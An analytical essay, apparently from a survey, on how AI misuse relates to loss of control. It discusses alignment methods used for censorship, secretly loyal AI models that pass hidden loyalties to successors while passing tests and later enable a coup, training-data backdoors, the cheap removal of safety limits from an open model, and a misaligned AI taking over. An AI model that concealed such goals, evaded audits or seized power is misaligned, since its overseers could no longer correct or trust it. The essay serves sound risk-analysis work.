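A technique that increases the risk of misuse may still be worth having if it reduces the risk of takeover by more. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a machine takeover is 20 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe through misuse is 2 per cent, and only one of them can happen. A technique that halves the takeover risk and triples the misuse risk lowers the total from 22 to 16 per cent. If it instead raised the misuse risk to 15 per cent, the total would rise to 25 per cent. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk, but a team needs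 to track both to make even a rough comparison.

The best reply is that alignment need not mean obedience. Companies already train models to refuse some requests, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that GPT-4 resisted harmful requests even from its own designers. But designers can retrain a model that refuses them, so this protection lasts only while they choose to keep it or someone else can make them keep it.

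Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think political measures offer more ways than technical ones to avoid trading one danger for the other. Slowing the race between developers, requiring outsiders to assess models before release and clarifying who pays for harm should reduce both dangers, or at least reduce one without increasing the other. It is less clear that more money for alignment research would do this, or that releasing a model's weights would, since a release spreads power but also gives more potential misusers access to the model. They also want research on methods that would prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone precise control over what the system does.

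### Alignment as a censor's tool

Governments and companies have already used alignment methods in ways that many alignment researchers would call misuse. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, collect examples from each stage of building a model. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to test their models with 20,000 to 70,000 questions. Companies must also prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model has to refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Western laboratories use the same method to stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb.

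In the United States, Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from his company's model Grok that he disagreed with. The changes apparently came through its system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before a conversation. One instruction, to be more "politically incorrect", led Grok to praise Hitler. A single edit thus produced both a possible case of misuse, since Musk was steering the model towards his own views, and a plain case of misalignment, since he presumably had not intended the resulting behaviour.

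Ball and Hackemann count the use of alignment as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful people at the expense of everyone else. Their definition covers misuse by developers, which DeepMind's leaves out. A laboratory could follow DeepMind's scheme fully without ever considering whether its refusal training would be useful for censorship.

The examples show that the methods transfer, but not that alignment research has increased censorship. Ball and Hackemann mention the objection that a government can ban foreign models, as China has done. They don't want alignment research to stop, but they ask for outside audits, competition between models, and tests that would reveal what a model suppresses even if its maker refuses to cooperate. Such tests would be especially valuable where the state is the censor, because Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's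 political remedies depend on a government that wants to prevent misuse.

### Loyal to one person

In 2025 Tom Davidson and colleagues described a danger that counts as both human misuse and loss of machine control. They considered how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power over a country. The people most likely to do this are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

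Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Wiener made a similar point when he wrote that a mechanical slave never reproves its master. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove the check that people's ability to refuse places on rulers, in several ways. Leaders could openly replace people with AI systems that answer only to them. They could keep the best systems to themselves, which would give them an enormous advantage in planning, hacking and weapons design. Or they could make AI systems secretly loyal to them.

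A hidden loyalty could spread from one AI model to the next. The head of a laboratory might replace most of the research staff with AI systems that follow his orders, then tell them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would help design its successor and pass the loyalty on. Each model would behave well in tests and appear to respect the law. Years later, the army might buy drones that run on a descendant of the first model, and during a coup the drones would obey the head of the laboratory.

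Someone who makes a general's drones ignore her orders and follow his is misusing an obedient system, but the general has lost control of it. The same is true when an employee locks the engineers out of the grid, or when Bostrom's disloyal programmer takes over a project's system. Bostrom thought background checks and code review were the familiar answer to such people, but these are little use if the culprit runs the company and has replaced the reviewers.

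Many of the precautions against human misuse also guard against a machine acting for itself. They include audits for hidden goals, monitoring of what AI systems do, openness about their capabilities, and security that stops insiders from tampering with training. An auditor can find a hidden goal without knowing beforehand whether a person planted it or training produced it by accident.

Security specialists have approached the same problem without starting from either misuse or loss of control. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) use an old distinction in information security between confidentiality, which means keeping secrets, and integrity, which means keeping a system free of unauthorised changes. They argue that developers have given some attention to model theft but too little to tampering. Their list of possible attackers includes misaligned AI agents as well as foreign states,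 insiders and terrorists, since any of these might corrupt a model.

They distinguish hidden loyalties from simpler backdoors, in which a trigger phrase sets off harmful behaviour. Backdoors are already practical. In one experiment they cite, 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant one in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They think current models lack the independence and awareness of their situation needed to scheme for a patron without a trigger, so the coup scenario remains a forecast.

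A defender of the old categories can reply that the auditor needs to know whom to distrust. If she is worried about an accident of training, she can report to the chief executive. If the chief executive may have planted the loyalty, she must report to someone he cannot dismiss. The distinction helps here, provided the people who use it remember that the person misusing the model may be the one running the company.

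The two dangers can also compete for priority. One reader of Davidson's work supposed that a human dictatorship would destroy a tenth of the future's value and a machine takeover nearly all of it. If a successful coup also ended the race that made a machine takeover likely, then preventing coups could do more harm than good whenever the chance of a machine takeover was above 10 per cent. Davidson has argued that rule by one person might be even worse than rule by machines, which would reverse the conclusion. Another reply was that most people would oppose the coup, so its leader could not rely on them to monitor his AI systems and would have to trust those systems to seize power for him. If they were misaligned, the coup would give them an opening to take over themselves, so on this view it offers no protection against a machine takeover.

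### Nielsen's case for looking at the power itself

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the power a superintelligence gives to whoever directs it, or to the machine itself if nobody does, is a more fundamental concern than whether it escapes control. He starts from Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, that there may be a technology that would devastate civilisation once discovered. Nielsen considers an especially bad version, a "recipe for ruin" that is cheap and easy to follow.

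If a member of a doomsday cult asked an aligned superintelligence for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola, it would refuse. But armies and some open-source developers will want systems without such limits, and people can remove the limits from systems that have them. Nielsen cites a study in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model so that it gave far more help with dangerous viruses. A deep understanding of nature is useful for both medicine and weapons, and Nielsen doubts that anyone can keep these uses separate for long.

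Nielsen concludes that much alignment work, although well meant, may increase the danger. Training on human ratings made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product, and its success helped set off the race towards superintelligence. Companies will pay for this kind of safety because customers want it. They have much less reason to pay for institutions that would keep dangerous technologies from spreading, so he advises people to work on such institutions. He suggests researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up the rest of society.

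His argument is strongest for precautions that work regardless of who or what is behind the threat. Laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can check each order for dangerous sequences, which would hinder a cultist, a government's secret programme or a misaligned machine. People who think only about escaped machines might never propose such checks.

Byrnes, who had defended the word "accident" against Krueger, objected that a single superintelligence may come to dominate the world, in which case its goals would determine nearly everything and alignment would be the goal after all. Nielsen answered that he had never denied that alignment matters. He regards it as a subsidiary goal that will nearly always have enough people working on it, and he believes the focus on it has both brought such a dominant system closer and made it less likely.

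That answer assumes that the market supplies enough alignment research, which there is reason to doubt. Customers can tell when a model is rude, but not when it has a hidden goal. Even AISI's researchers could not tell whether Anthropic's newer models were actually safer than Mythos 5. Companies may therefore spend generously on the alignment that sells products and too little on the kind that would matter if Byrnes is right.

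### Where the attention goes

In the most relevant recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The experts estimated the chance that, by late 2030, each risk would cause a catastrophe, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparably bad.

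| Risk | If current practice continues | With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" is a misuse category. The top-ranked category, "dangerous capabilities", covers abilities such as deception and weapons design that could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or simple failure. The order of the top two means little, because their margins of error overlap almost completely. But the experts considered neither misuse nor misalignment negligible compared with the other, and they gave their highest estimate to a category that includes both.

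These figures are opinions, and $100 billion is a low threshold compared with human extinction. Experts who think a machine takeover is unlikely before 2030 but probable later would give misalignment a low score here. The survey is therefore a better guide to the next few years than to superintelligence.

Government attention follows a different pattern. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 enacted and proposed American federal documents on AI whose last major activity was between January 2020 and January 2026. A language model scored how fully each document dealt with the same 24 risks. Security, reliability and governance failures received far more attention than most social and economic risks or risks from AI systems interacting with each other. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that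 mentioned it described detailed measures.

Power centralisation shows the most interesting mismatch between expert concern and governance coverage. When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to name their three greatest concerns, 23.5 per cent included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. Yet the MIT AI Risk Repository lists it among the five least-covered risks in a larger collection of more than 1,000 governance documents.

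Critics of the two-part division would expect such a gap, because a company can accumulate enormous power without a malicious customer or a malfunction. The gap could also arise because governments deal with monopolies mainly through competition law, and the collection mostly leaves out laws not specifically about AI. Politicians may also be slow to restrict a kind of power they would like to have. Hung and colleagues warn that their counts measure attention in documents, not how well anyone is protected.

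Research spending is harder to judge. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite counts that put AI safety at between less than 1 per cent and 2 per cent of all AI publications, so probably no part of the field is crowded, although laboratories do a good deal of work that they never publish. The counts do not show how the research divides between misuse and loss of control, or whether separating the two has changed where the money goes. Finding out would require comparing grants and papers by category from before 2016 with those from after 2018.

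The sorting would be contentious, because a paper on hidden loyalties could go under either heading. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares several schemes and calls their categories "fairly subjective". The MIT classification, which the AI Incident Database also uses, partly avoids the problem by recording separately whether a human or an AI caused the harm and whether the harm was intentional, so a researcher could count the combinations as well as the pure cases.

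### What the public and officials understand

Nielsen believes that too much talk of rogue machines has led many people to dismiss the whole danger. They find it implausible that a machine would escape human control, so they stop listening before they hear about misuse, such as a cultist using a virus. If he is right, naming misuse separately should help, since a person can reject one threat and still take the other seriously. But the categories can also lead people to misread an argument. Some of Nielsen's readers told him he was wrong to rule out rogue machines, and others that he was really worried about misuse. He had said neither, but they seem to have assumed he must be on one side.

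These are anecdotes, like Byrnes's stories about his listeners, and surveys of policymakers do not yet provide much more evidence. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports on surveys from 2022 and 2023 and identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI. That study asked 690 local officials about uses such as driverless cars and automated surgery. The 2025 paper also cites a comparison in which American voters rated society-wide risks from AI as more likely and more serious than experts did. The public may therefore already be worried enough, but lack a clear idea of which precautions would help.

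An experiment could test whether separating misuse from loss of control changes people's priorities. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a suitable design. Participants answered questions before and after reading briefing packets that varied in how far they described AI in human terms. The questions included whether the user, the developer or the AI system itself was responsible for a harm, and how worried participants were about losing control to AI. Researchers could adapt this design by giving one group a briefing about an employee who orders a blackout and another group one about a grid system that ignores an order to stop. They could then ask both groups which safeguards they would pay for.
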